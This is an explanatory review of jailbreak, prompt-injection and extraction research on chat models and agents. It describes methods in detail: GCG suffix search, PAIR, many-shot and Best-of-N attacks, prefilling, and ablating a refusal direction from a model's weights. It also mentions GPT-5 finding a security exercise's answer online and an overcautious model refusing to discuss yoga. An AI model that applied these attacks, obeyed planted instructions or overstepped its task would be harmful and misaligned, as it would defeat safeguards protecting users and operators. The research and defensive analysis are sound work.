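# Jailbreaks and data extraction against aligned language models, and how agent pipelines change the threat

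## What is attacked, who attacks, and what counts as success

A large language model is a program that generates text. An aligned model is one that its developers have trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The chat assistants of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run on aligned models. Most research on attacking these models has aimed at either jailbreaks or training-data extraction. A jailbreak is an input that makes an aligned model produce output that it was trained not to produce or that its operator's rules forbid, such as directions for making a weapon. Training-data extraction means getting a model to output text from its training data verbatim or nearly so, and that text can include people's private details.

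Companies now build the same models into agent pipelines, or agents, which are systems that search the web, read a user's email, keep notes between sessions and fill in forms. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have neglected agents in favour of standalone models, even though agents are much easier to attack. An attacker can reach an agent through a web page without talking to it directly, and a mistake can result in a payment or a sent email, where a chat model would only have produced bad text.

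### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Software around the model picks one of the likelier tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again for the next token. The probability of a whole text x₁, …, xₙ is the product of the probabilities at each step, p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). In both jailbreaks and extraction attacks, the attacker tries to find a beginning that makes some unwanted continuation probable.

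The probabilities depend on the model's weights, billions of numbers that developers set by training. In pre-training, they run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and repeatedly adjust the weights to give a higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. The direction of each adjustment comes from the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error. The model mostly learns general patterns, such as grammar, common facts and the layout of a computer program. Sometimes the weights also encode a specific passage so closely that an attacker can recover it from the model, which is called memorisation. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) identifies rare, duplicated and over-represented sequences as the most exposed to extraction.

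After pre-training, a model only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions in the style of an exam paper. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations with good replies and then, usually, on ratings of its own replies. The examples include harmful requests paired with refusals. This training adjusts the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so that a refusal is usually the most likely continuation of a harmful request. The model contains no separate mechanism for blocking harmful replies.

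The operator, the company that puts the model into a product, then writes a system prompt. This text appears at the start of every conversation and sets the assistant's job, tone and prohibitions. A bank's system prompt might limit the assistant to questions about accounts.

The model receives the system prompt, the user's messages, its own earlier replies and any documents as a single sequence of tokens. Role tags mark where each part begins and which source it belongs to. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the ranking these tags should convey. System prompts outrank user messages, and the model should treat text from a tool such as a browser as information, never as instructions. But the tags are themselves tokens, and the ranking holds only as far as training has made the model follow it. The independent developer Simon Willison points out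 in his blog series *Prompt injection* (2025) that any difference between instructions and other text ends up flattened into one list of integers.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes attacks on agents as the latest form of an old computer security problem, which arises whenever a system does not clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted data. The classic case is SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a field meant for a name and the database runs them.

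### One errand, step by step

An agent might be asked to find and buy a particular pair of trainers, an errand like those Li and colleagues gave to commercial agents. An ordinary program, the agent loop, runs the model repeatedly and carries out the actions that the model's output specifies.

1. The loop puts together the first input from the system prompt, the user's request and a list of tools. A tool is a program or service that the model can call, such as a search engine, a browser, an email account or a command line.
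2. The model outputs a short piece of structured text with the name of the search tool and a query. The loop recognises the format, runs the search, adds the results to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer text.
3. One result is a forum thread about shoe shops. The model outputs a call to open it, and the loop fetches the page and adds its text, or a screenshot, to the input. This step uses the agent's web access.
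4. The user wants the same size as last year. The loop searches the user's stored emails for the old receipt and places the best match in the input. This is retrieval, which covers fetching documents from the web as well as from a private store.
5. The shop's order form requires an address and a card number. Both come from memory, meaning text that the agent saved in an earlier session and now reads again.
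6. The model outputs calls that type the details into the form and press the button. The shop charges the card, the loop adds the confirmation page to the sequence, and the model writes a closing message to the user.

By the time the shop charges the card, the sequence holds text from the operator, the user, a search engine, last year's shop, this year's shop and whoever posted in the forum. Agents differ in which of these parts they have and how much of them the user can inspect. MultiOn, one of the commercial web agents that Li and colleagues attacked, could keep a card number in its long-term memory well after a purchase, and its users could not see what that memory contained.

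### Two aims, two attackers

Attacks on chat models aim to elicit forbidden output or extract private information. Attacks on agents have the same aims, but both categories are broader. Forbidden output includes forbidden actions, because a tool call is also output. Private information includes whatever the agent holds or can fetch, as well as anything the model memorised in training. Sending this information out of the system to an attacker is called exfiltration.

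There are two kinds of attacker. A malicious user talks to the model directly and endangers other people or the operator. A third-party attacker is outside the conversation but controls something the agent reads or calls, such as a forum post, a document in a database or the output of an online service. This attacker typically turns the agent against its own user. Li and colleagues call this second kind an external attacker and regard it as the threat specific to agents.

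| | Forbidden output or action | Private information |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user | Gets weapon instructions from a chat model, or has an agent post spam | Extracts memorised training text, or other people's documents from a shared store |
| Third-party attacker | Plants text that makes an agent install malware or send fraudulent emails | Plants text that makes an agent hand over a card number |

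The right defence for private information depends on where the data is stored. Natanzi and Tang observe that a defence against memorisation does not stop a retrieval system from returning documents too freely, and that access rules on documents do not protect a password in the system prompt. Li and colleagues point out that an agent is doing its task properly when it enters a card number at a trusted shop's checkout, but that the same number entered in a scammer's form is stolen. A filter that checked only the agent's output could not distinguish the two cases.

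An agent that oversteps with no attacker involved is a different problem. In one of CAISI's evaluations, for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the answer to a security exercise online instead of solving it.

Attackers also differ in what they can see. White-box attackers can read the model's weights and gradients, as anyone can who downloads a fully published model. They can use the gradients, which also guide training, to search for inputs that make a forbidden reply more probable. Black-box attackers see only outputs, like users of commercial assistants. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, adds a grey-box setting in which the attacker also gets limited signals such as token probabilities. A third-party attacker may have even less access. Li and colleagues planted posts and web pages for closed commercial agents, and assumed an attacker with no direct view of the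 agent.

### Jailbreak and indirect prompt injection

A third-party attacker's main method is indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the model will read while working for someone else. A jailbreak gets the model to do something its training or operator rules out, whereas an injected instruction may be for an ordinary action, such as forwarding an email, that the agent should carry out for its user but not for an outsider. An attacker can also combine the two by planting a request the model would normally refuse along with a jailbreak to get past the refusal.

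People use the term "prompt injection" inconsistently. Willison popularised it in September 2022 for attacks on applications built on top of models, by analogy with SQL injection. Willison (2024) complained that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup*, Willison (2025) attributed the confusion to people who did not know about SQL injection and guessed that the term meant putting a bad prompt into a chatbot.

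Researchers also distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection in different ways. Natanzi and Tang treat jailbreaking as a possible subclass or goal of prompt injection. For Ye and colleagues, a chat jailbreak counts as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged source, such as the system prompt. CAISI uses "agent hijacking" for indirect prompt injection that causes an agent to take unintended, harmful actions. Li and colleagues call the distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection disputed and describe the instructions planted on their own web pages as jailbreak prompts. The label on a published figure is therefore a poor guide to what the experimenters did, and it is safer to check who wrote the hostile text and whom the model was serving.

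### Attack success rate and repeated attempts

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its goal. For jailbreaks, Hong and colleagues define it over a sample S of harmful requests. The experimenter applies the attack to each request s, a judge (a person or a program) marks the reply with Y(s) = 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not, and the rate is the average, (1/|S|) · Σ Y(s). They stress that the rate applies to a specific combination of model, attack, defence, sample and judge, so the same attack may score differently if any of the others changes. With agents, the goal is often an event that the experimenter can check directly. CAISI, for example, counted a hijacking as successful if the agent completed the attacker's planted task.

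Some studies report a second version of the rate, the share of targets on which the attack works at least once within a stated number of attempts. The two can lie far apart. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 1%, an attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 70 attempts, 63% in 100, and over 99% in 500. More generally, when p is small, an attacker who makes 1/p attempts has about a 63% chance of success. This arithmetic supports Willison's remark that in application security a defence that stops 99% of attacks has failed, because an attacker will keep trying.

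Real attempts do not fit the formula well. CAISI tested five planted tasks on an agent powered by an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient to stealing and deleting the user's largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate over the five tasks was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. With p = 57%, the formula predicts almost 100% for 25 attempts.

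Uneven difficulty can account for a gap like this, and CAISI found that some of its tasks succeeded far more often than others. If one task works half the time and another never works, the average success rate is 25% after one attempt and still only 50% after 25, while the formula applied to the average would give 99.9%. Applying the formula to each target separately and then averaging the results avoids this error. Even on a single target, the formula can overestimate success when the software always picks the most probable token, because the same input will tend to produce the same failure. It can underestimate success when an attacker learns from each failure and raises p on later attempts. An attack designed or tuned in this way against the particular defence under test is an adaptive attack.

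The size of k depends on how easily an attacker can try again. An operator can slow down or ban a user who keeps probing a chat model. A hostile web page is harder to limit, because every agent that visits it gives the attacker another attempt with no further effort. Motivated people also try many times. In a public competition to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models, CAISI counted more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 participants, an average of several hundred each.

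## Why trained refusals fail

Refusal training does not remove what a model learned in pre-training, so a jailbreak can still bring it out. Researchers proposed the main explanations of why jailbreaks work in 2023 and 2024, based on experiments with models that have since been replaced. Work from 2025 and 2026 confirms parts of these explanations and corrects others, especially for models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

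### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. The first, competing objectives, arises because developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt on which these goals conflict. Some prompts tell the model to start its reply with an eager, agreeable phrase. The instruction looks harmless, so instruction training favours obeying it, and a refusal would be an unlikely continuation of such a phrase. Other prompts forbid the usual wording of refusals, such as apologies and disclaimers.

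Mismatched generalisation arises because pre-training covers many more kinds of text than safety training does. A model can therefore understand requests in forms for which it has seen no examples of refusal. Wei and colleagues encoded requests in Base64, which represents data as strings of letters and digits. Other attacks of this kind use ciphers, altered spellings, translation or unusual output formats.

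The team tested 30 methods on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then among the strongest models, and on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. They used 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests and labelled the replies by hand. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered 3% of the requests and Claude answered none. Telling GPT-4 to begin its reply agreeably raised its rate to 22%, while telling it to begin with a plain greeting raised it only to 6%. Forbidding the wording of refusals raised the rate to 25%, and reversing those rules to encourage apologies brought it to 0%. These controls suggest that the specific instruction matters, though with 32 requests the difference between 22% and 6% is seven successes against two.

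Encoding requests in Base64 worked on 34% of requests to GPT-4 and 38% to Claude, but only 3% to GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to decode the input, so this weakness appeared as models became more capable. The strongest combination of techniques worked on 94% of requests to GPT-4 and 81% to Claude. Every request succeeded with at least one method on each model. All the role-play attacks failed on Claude, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but this training did not protect it from the other attacks.

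Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would not solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what the training rewards, and each new capability can allow a new form of request that safety training did not cover. They called for safeguards as sophisticated as the model itself, since a filter that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

Their evidence for the causes was indirect because they could not inspect these models' weights or training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats the two causes as a prominent hypothesis and describes the reasons for failure as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) revisits mismatched generalisation with attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

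### Refusal in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) studied why an agreeable opening matters so much. They used Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models that Meta and Google had published in both pre-trained and aligned versions. The aligned Llama model began its reply with one of two stock phrases on 96.1% of 330 harmful requests.

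The researchers then made the pre-trained versions, which had no safety training, start their replies with a refusal phrase. The most effective phrase cut the share of harmful replies from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma, so the models behaved almost like aligned ones. Safety training could therefore achieve nearly the same result by changing little more than the probabilities of the first few words.

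To check whether it does, the team compared the two versions of each model along the text of harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each position this is

D = Σ p(t) · log(p(t) / q(t)),

where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the aligned and pre-trained versions give to token t after the same preceding text, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two versions make identical predictions. It was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Qi and colleagues called this pattern shallow safety alignment.

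The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x shows how such a gap can survive training:

p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) · p(h₂, …, hₙ | x, h₁).

Training can bring the product close to zero by making the first token h₁ very improbable, without changing the probability of the tokens that follow it. The usual methods put little pressure on those later tokens. People who write example conversations do not write replies that start to comply and then refuse. When developers later train the model on ratings of its own replies, the model almost never produces a harmful opening, so the ratings rarely penalise what would follow one.

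An attacker can exploit the gap by prefilling, which means writing the start of the model's reply. This requires either control of the software that runs an open model or a commercial service that offers prefilling. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama model continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, the rate rose to 57.0%.

Qi and colleagues also tested a remedy, which supports their case more strongly than a correlation would. They fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on 256 examples of replies that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal, along with ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. The success rate of attacks with 40 prefilled tokens fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. On the same requests, the success rate of varying the randomness settings fell from 54.9% to 11.3%. Attacks using hostile suffixes, which a search algorithm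 adds to the request, still succeeded 18.4% of the time, down from 36.5%. Shallow alignment therefore accounts for much of the weakness in this model, but probably not all of it.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats shallow alignment as established in current models but proposes a different remedy. It trains the model to write an assessment and a decision before the answer. The resulting changes in token probabilities spread over the assessment, peak near the decision and fade during the answer. Safety still depends on an early part of the output, but no longer on a stock refusal phrase.

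### One direction in the activations

As a model processes a token, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. This list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and many researchers think concepts correspond to directions in this space. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights (*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, 2024).

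They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. This gave a candidate direction r for every layer and for every template token between the end of the instruction and the start of the reply. They kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on separate instructions. To remove it, they replaced every activation x with

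x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂,

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The new activation has no component along r.

The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions before r was removed, and largely stopped refusing afterward. Adding r to the activations had the opposite effect, and one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous. For most of the models, removing r changed scores in general knowledge, science and mathematics by no more than statistical noise, but scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, consistently fell.

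An attacker who has the weights can permanently remove the direction from them, for less than $5 in the case of a 70-billion-parameter model. Compliance after the removal varied with the model and system prompt. In one benchmark, Llama-2 7B complied with 22.6% of requests under its default system prompt and 79.9% without it, while Qwen 7B complied with 79.2% with its system prompt and 74.8% without. Arditi and colleagues called their work an existence proof and cautioned that the direction might represent something like "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

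Later work found more than a single direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions with gradients instead of averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones, which are whole regions of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions. Perpendicular directions can still influence each other in later layers, so they also looked for directions that stay unaffected when another is removed, and found several. In one Gemma model, removing four or more of these together produced more jailbreaks than removing the direction found by averaging. They optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, so the search may have missed other mechanisms.

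*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety and refusals because a request is unclear. Each category has its own direction, but pushing the activations along any of them gives a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. A single direction is therefore still useful for controlling refusal, even though it describes the whole mechanism poorly. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still uses the averaging method to extract a refusal direction from two newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

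### How far the accounts agree

These accounts can describe the same jailbreak at different levels. Demanding an agreeable opening makes instruction-following conflict with refusal, and it works because safety training has hardly changed the model's predictions for the tokens after the opening. Arditi and colleagues measured activations just before the reply starts, which is also where a model that does not reason first has to determine whether to refuse.

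In Qwen 1.8B, an adversarial suffix strongly reduced activations along the refusal direction, while random suffixes of the same length did not. Attention, the mechanism by which a model takes information from earlier tokens, also shifted from the harmful instruction to the suffix. The test covered only one suffix and one small model.

The accounts differ on whether a jailbroken model still represents a request as harmful. With mismatched generalisation, an unfamiliar form may prevent it from doing so, whereas with competing objectives, the model may represent the harm and still comply because other training outweighs refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence that models can represent harmfulness separately from refusal. Activations at the last token of the instruction clustered by whether the request was harmful, while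 activations at the end of the template tokens that follow it clustered by whether the model refused. Deleting those template tokens cut Llama 3 8B's refusals of harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises this work as finding that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal but leave the model's internal representation of harm in place. That pattern fits competing objectives better than mismatched generalisation. It also suggests that a monitor reading the model's activations could catch some jailbreaks that succeed against the model, though it might miss a request whose form hides the harm from the model.

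### How further training weakens refusals

Businesses often fine-tune an aligned model for their own tasks, and this can weaken its refusals even when nobody intends it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* with GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and Llama-2-7B-Chat. They tested the models with 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and had GPT-4 rate the replies. The table gives the share of replies that received the highest harm rating.

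| Data used for fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7B-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 10 harmless examples of a fully obedient persona | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions and answers | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

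The persona figures are the highest the team recorded across several training lengths. None of the moderation systems they tried flagged the persona examples. The run with 10 harmful examples on GPT-3.5 Turbo cost less than $0.20. Mixing refusals into the training data only partly restored the original behaviour. With 500 refusals added to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the initial 5.5%.

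The team suggested that the model might forget its safety training as its weights changed, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with caution. Shallow alignment is a more specific explanation. In 2024 experiments, Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmful examples produced the largest gradients and changes in probability at the first few tokens of the reply. Six steps of this fine-tuning raised the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 87.9%. Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets may have a similar effect more slowly, since nearly every example starts with a helpful answer, which makes the model less likely to begin with a refusal.

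To test this explanation, the researchers penalised changes to the first five tokens during fine-tuning. When they trained Llama on summaries of conversations, the harmful rate was 3.2% with the penalty and 23.4% without it, and the model learned to summarise almost equally well either way. The penalty is useful to a company that fine-tunes models for customers, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

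Harmless data does not always have this effect. Without any penalty, the same summaries raised Gemma's harmful rate only from 1.8% to 2.0%, and school mathematics problems raised Llama's from 1.5% to 3.3%. More recently, Yong and Bach found that models trained to reason on harmless tasks such as mathematics may reason their way into complying with harmful requests, as summarised in Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Fine-tuning can also make models reproduce memorised text, a separate problem from the loss of refusals.

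### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, which can run to many sentences, before its final reply. The first tokens of its output are therefore not the first tokens of its answer, and the earlier accounts may not apply. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 prompts, some clearly harmful and others borderline. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five replies from each chain. If a model decided whether to refuse before it started reasoning, replies to the same prompt would vary as much within one chain as between chains. In all four models, they varied much less within a chain, so the reasoning did influence whether the model refused.

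The researchers then looked for when the outcome became fixed, using prompts where different chains of thought led to different results. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often determined the outcome. On one request about fraud, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. This looks much like shallow alignment, except that the decisive tokens are at the start of the reasoning. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. OpenAI had trained that model to reason about its safety rules, whereas the DeepSeek model had learned by imitating a larger model's output. The two also differ in size, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of training.

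The refusal direction carries over only partly. Removing it made all four models more compliant, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically dropped by 5–30%. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of activations and text separately in the same DeepSeek model. Changing the activations reversed a refusal 39% of the time when they kept the original chain of thought, and 70% of the time when they deleted it. When the model wrote a new chain under the changed activations, the figure rose to 94%. The new chain retained 48% of this effect even after they restored normal activations. Written reasoning can therefore protect a refusal, but an attacker can also manipulate that reasoning.

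A refusal can also fail at the end of a model's reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) reports that in many poorly aligned reasoning models, an internal refusal signal stays strong during the chain of thought and drops sharply at the last tokens before the answer. The paper attributes part of the drop to a few attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Training on the examples with the largest drops achieved comparable safety gains with 1.7% of the usual safety data.

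Researchers disagree about whether more reasoning makes a model safer. Zaremba and colleagues reported in 2025 that giving a model more computation while it answers can improve its resistance to attack. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that long stretches of harmless reasoning reduce resistance, because they weaken the refusal signal and draw attention away from the harmful part of the request. These results could both hold if extra reasoning strengthens a refusal when it concerns the safety of the request but weakens it when it concerns something unrelated, such as a puzzle.

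## How jailbreak prompts are found automatically

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, trying different phrasings until one worked. Since 2023, researchers have automated this search with programs that propose a prompt, measure how well it did and try again. If the program has access to the model's weights, it can measure how close a failed prompt came to working; otherwise it can use only the model's replies.

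### Gradient search on open models

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a white-box method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). Given a harmful request and a model whose weights the attacker can read, GCG produces a suffix, a short string of tokens that the attacker adds to the end of the request. The suffix usually looks like gibberish.

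The search needs a number to minimise. Zou and colleagues picked a target opening t₁, …, t_H, an agreeable phrase that repeats the request, because a model that has started its reply this way tends to go on and comply. The loss for a suffix s is

L(s) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | request + s),

which falls as the opening becomes more probable. The opening has to repeat the request. If the target were a single agreeable word, the search might settle on a suffix that cancels the request and asks for a joke.

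The search then runs as follows.

1. The program starts with a suffix of 20 filler tokens.
2. It computes the gradient of the loss at each suffix position. This gives an estimate of how the loss would change if any other token in the vocabulary stood there.
3. It lists the 256 most promising replacements for each position.
4. It draws 512 candidates at random from these lists, each differing from the current suffix by one token.
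5. It runs the model on every candidate, computes the true loss and keeps the best one.
6. It goes back to step 2, for 500 rounds in all.

Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, and swapping a token is a much larger change, so the estimates are only good enough to produce a shortlist. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 640,000 possible single-token changes to a 20-token suffix. The program uses the gradient to narrow these to 5,120, then checks a tenth of them.

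To make one suffix work for many requests, Zou and colleagues summed the losses over 25 requests, adding each one only after the suffix worked on the earlier ones. On 100 requests not used in the search, the suffix succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and 84% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. AutoPrompt, an older method that tests replacements at only one position per round, matched the 98% on Vicuna but reached only 35% on Llama. Oddly, suffixes found separately for each request did worse on Llama than the shared suffix, succeeding 56% of the time.

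### Why some suffixes work on closed models

An attacker cannot compute gradients for a closed commercial model, but can run the search on open models and try the resulting suffixes on the closed one. Zou and colleagues found suffixes using Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, and tested them on closed models with 388 new requests. The table shows the share of requests on which their best short suffix worked, and the share on which at least one of four suffixes worked.

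| Closed model | Request alone | Best short suffix | Any of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

PaLM 2, a Google model, had eight chances per prompt because its replies varied, so its figures are not comparable with the rest.

Suffixes transfer between models partly because of how the search works. When it covers several models, it keeps a token only if the token lowers their combined loss, which favours weaknesses the models share. Adding Guanaco to the search raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6%. Transfer improved during the first half of the search, then declined while the loss on the open models kept falling, a sign that the suffix was becoming too specific to them.

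Shared training data may also contribute. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's outputs, and Zou and colleagues suggested that this could be why the attack worked so well on GPT models. Another of their results does not fit this explanation neatly, because suffixes from Llama models fine-tuned on Claude's outputs had the highest average success across a group of black-box models.

GCG suffixes also transferred unreliably between models. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) tried suffixes optimized on Vicuna against Claude and later versions of the GPT models. The suffixes worked on 57% of requests to GPT-3.5, 4% to GPT-4 and none to Claude. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against such suffixes since the earlier tests, but the requests and the judge also differed. Judges for this attack have varied a good deal. *Baseline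 Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success, and Chao and colleagues found that a rule of this type wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless replies in their sample.

### Attacker models that rewrite prompts

Chao and colleagues replaced the gradient with a second language model. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), needs only the target's replies. A system prompt gives this attacker model the harmful goal and suggests an approach, such as role play or an appeal to authority. The attacker writes a candidate prompt, the target replies, and a judge model scores the reply. If the attempt fails, the attacker receives the prompt, reply and score, writes down what to improve, then writes a new version. The target receives each version without any record of the earlier ones. The resulting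 jailbreak is written in ordinary language.

PAIR runs 30 of these exchanges in parallel for up to three rounds each, or up to 90 queries per request. Chao and colleagues chose many short exchanges because most successes came in the first or second round and the attacker model kept repeating itself in very long ones. They tested 100 harmful requests using Mixtral, an open model, as the attacker.

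| Target | Requests jailbroken | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 10.0 |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 23.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 33.0 |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 23.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4% | 56.0 |
| Claude 1 | 3% | 13.7 |
| Claude 2 | 0% | – |

The query averages leave out failed requests, each of which used all 90 queries. Including them raises the average to about 120 queries per successful jailbreak on GPT-4 and 2,900 on Claude 1. The "twenty queries" in the paper's title therefore applies only to requests for which the attack works.

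A stronger model does not always make a better attacker. When the target was Vicuna, GPT-3.5 found jailbreaks for 69% of requests, while Mixtral found them for 88% and the much smaller Vicuna, attacking itself, found them for 78%. Chao and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5's safety training made it less effective. Training a model specifically to attack can make up for small size. The survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes attackers with about 1 billion weights, trained by reinforcement learning, that jailbreak much larger models.

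An attacker can also learn which known jailbreak to try instead of writing a new one. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) treats this as a bandit problem, in which a program tries different options and gradually favours those that have worked. Even with only the ten weakest jailbreaks in the collection, this method succeeded about 50% of the time on average across 15 target models, compared with about 20% for choosing at random.

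### Hundreds of examples in one prompt

Many-shot jailbreaking involves almost no search. The attacker fills a long prompt with an invented dialogue in which an assistant complies with one harmful request after another, and puts the real request at the end. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, tried this with up to hundreds of examples, or shots, on models including Claude 2.0, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. As the number of examples n grew, the negative log probability of a harmful reply fell roughly as a power law,

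−log p(harmful reply) ≈ C · n^(−α),

where C and α are constants that depend on the model and task. Such a curve is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so results with few examples give some idea of what more would achieve.

Models also improve at harmless tasks when their input contains worked examples, an effect researchers call in-context learning. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a blog post about the research, reports that this improvement follows the same kind of power law. The attack therefore seems to exploit an ability that developers want to keep. Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author of the paper, writes that fine-tuning against the attack increased the number of examples needed but left the scaling unchanged. Modifying the prompt worked better and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

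### Repeated random variation

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) showed in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* that an attacker can succeed without gradients or a clever prompt. Their program takes a plain harmful request and randomly changes its spelling and capitalisation while keeping it readable. It sends the altered request to the target and has GPT-4o judge the reply, then repeats with fresh changes until GPT-4o judges a reply harmful or the program has made N attempts. People then checked the replies GPT-4o had flagged.

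Given up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, the method succeeded on 89% of them for GPT-4o, 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single attempt with the plain request worked 0.6% of the time on Claude and never on Gemini. Similar random changes to images and speech also worked, for example on 56% of requests shown to GPT-4o as pictures of text.

The specific changes seem to matter little. Hughes and colleagues found no pattern that separated the successful variations from the others, and when they resent a successful text prompt, it produced a harmful reply only about 30% of the time. But resending the unaltered request was much less effective. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, trying 500 altered copies of each request succeeded on about 3.5 times as many requests as sending the original 500 times. The alterations make the replies more varied, and the program keeps sampling until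 it gets a harmful one.

Hughes and colleagues fitted the attack success rate (ASR) to the power law

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b).

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's figures show how it works. The success rate was 41.19% after 100 attempts and 77.99% after 10,000. With natural logarithms, −log(ASR) fell from 0.887 to 0.249, which gives b = log(0.887 / 0.249) / log(100) ≈ 0.276 and a = 0.887 · 100^0.276 ≈ 3.16. For 1,000 attempts, the law then predicts

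−log(ASR) = 3.16 · 1,000^(−0.276) ≈ 0.47,

or a success rate of 62.5%. The measured rate was 62.7%.

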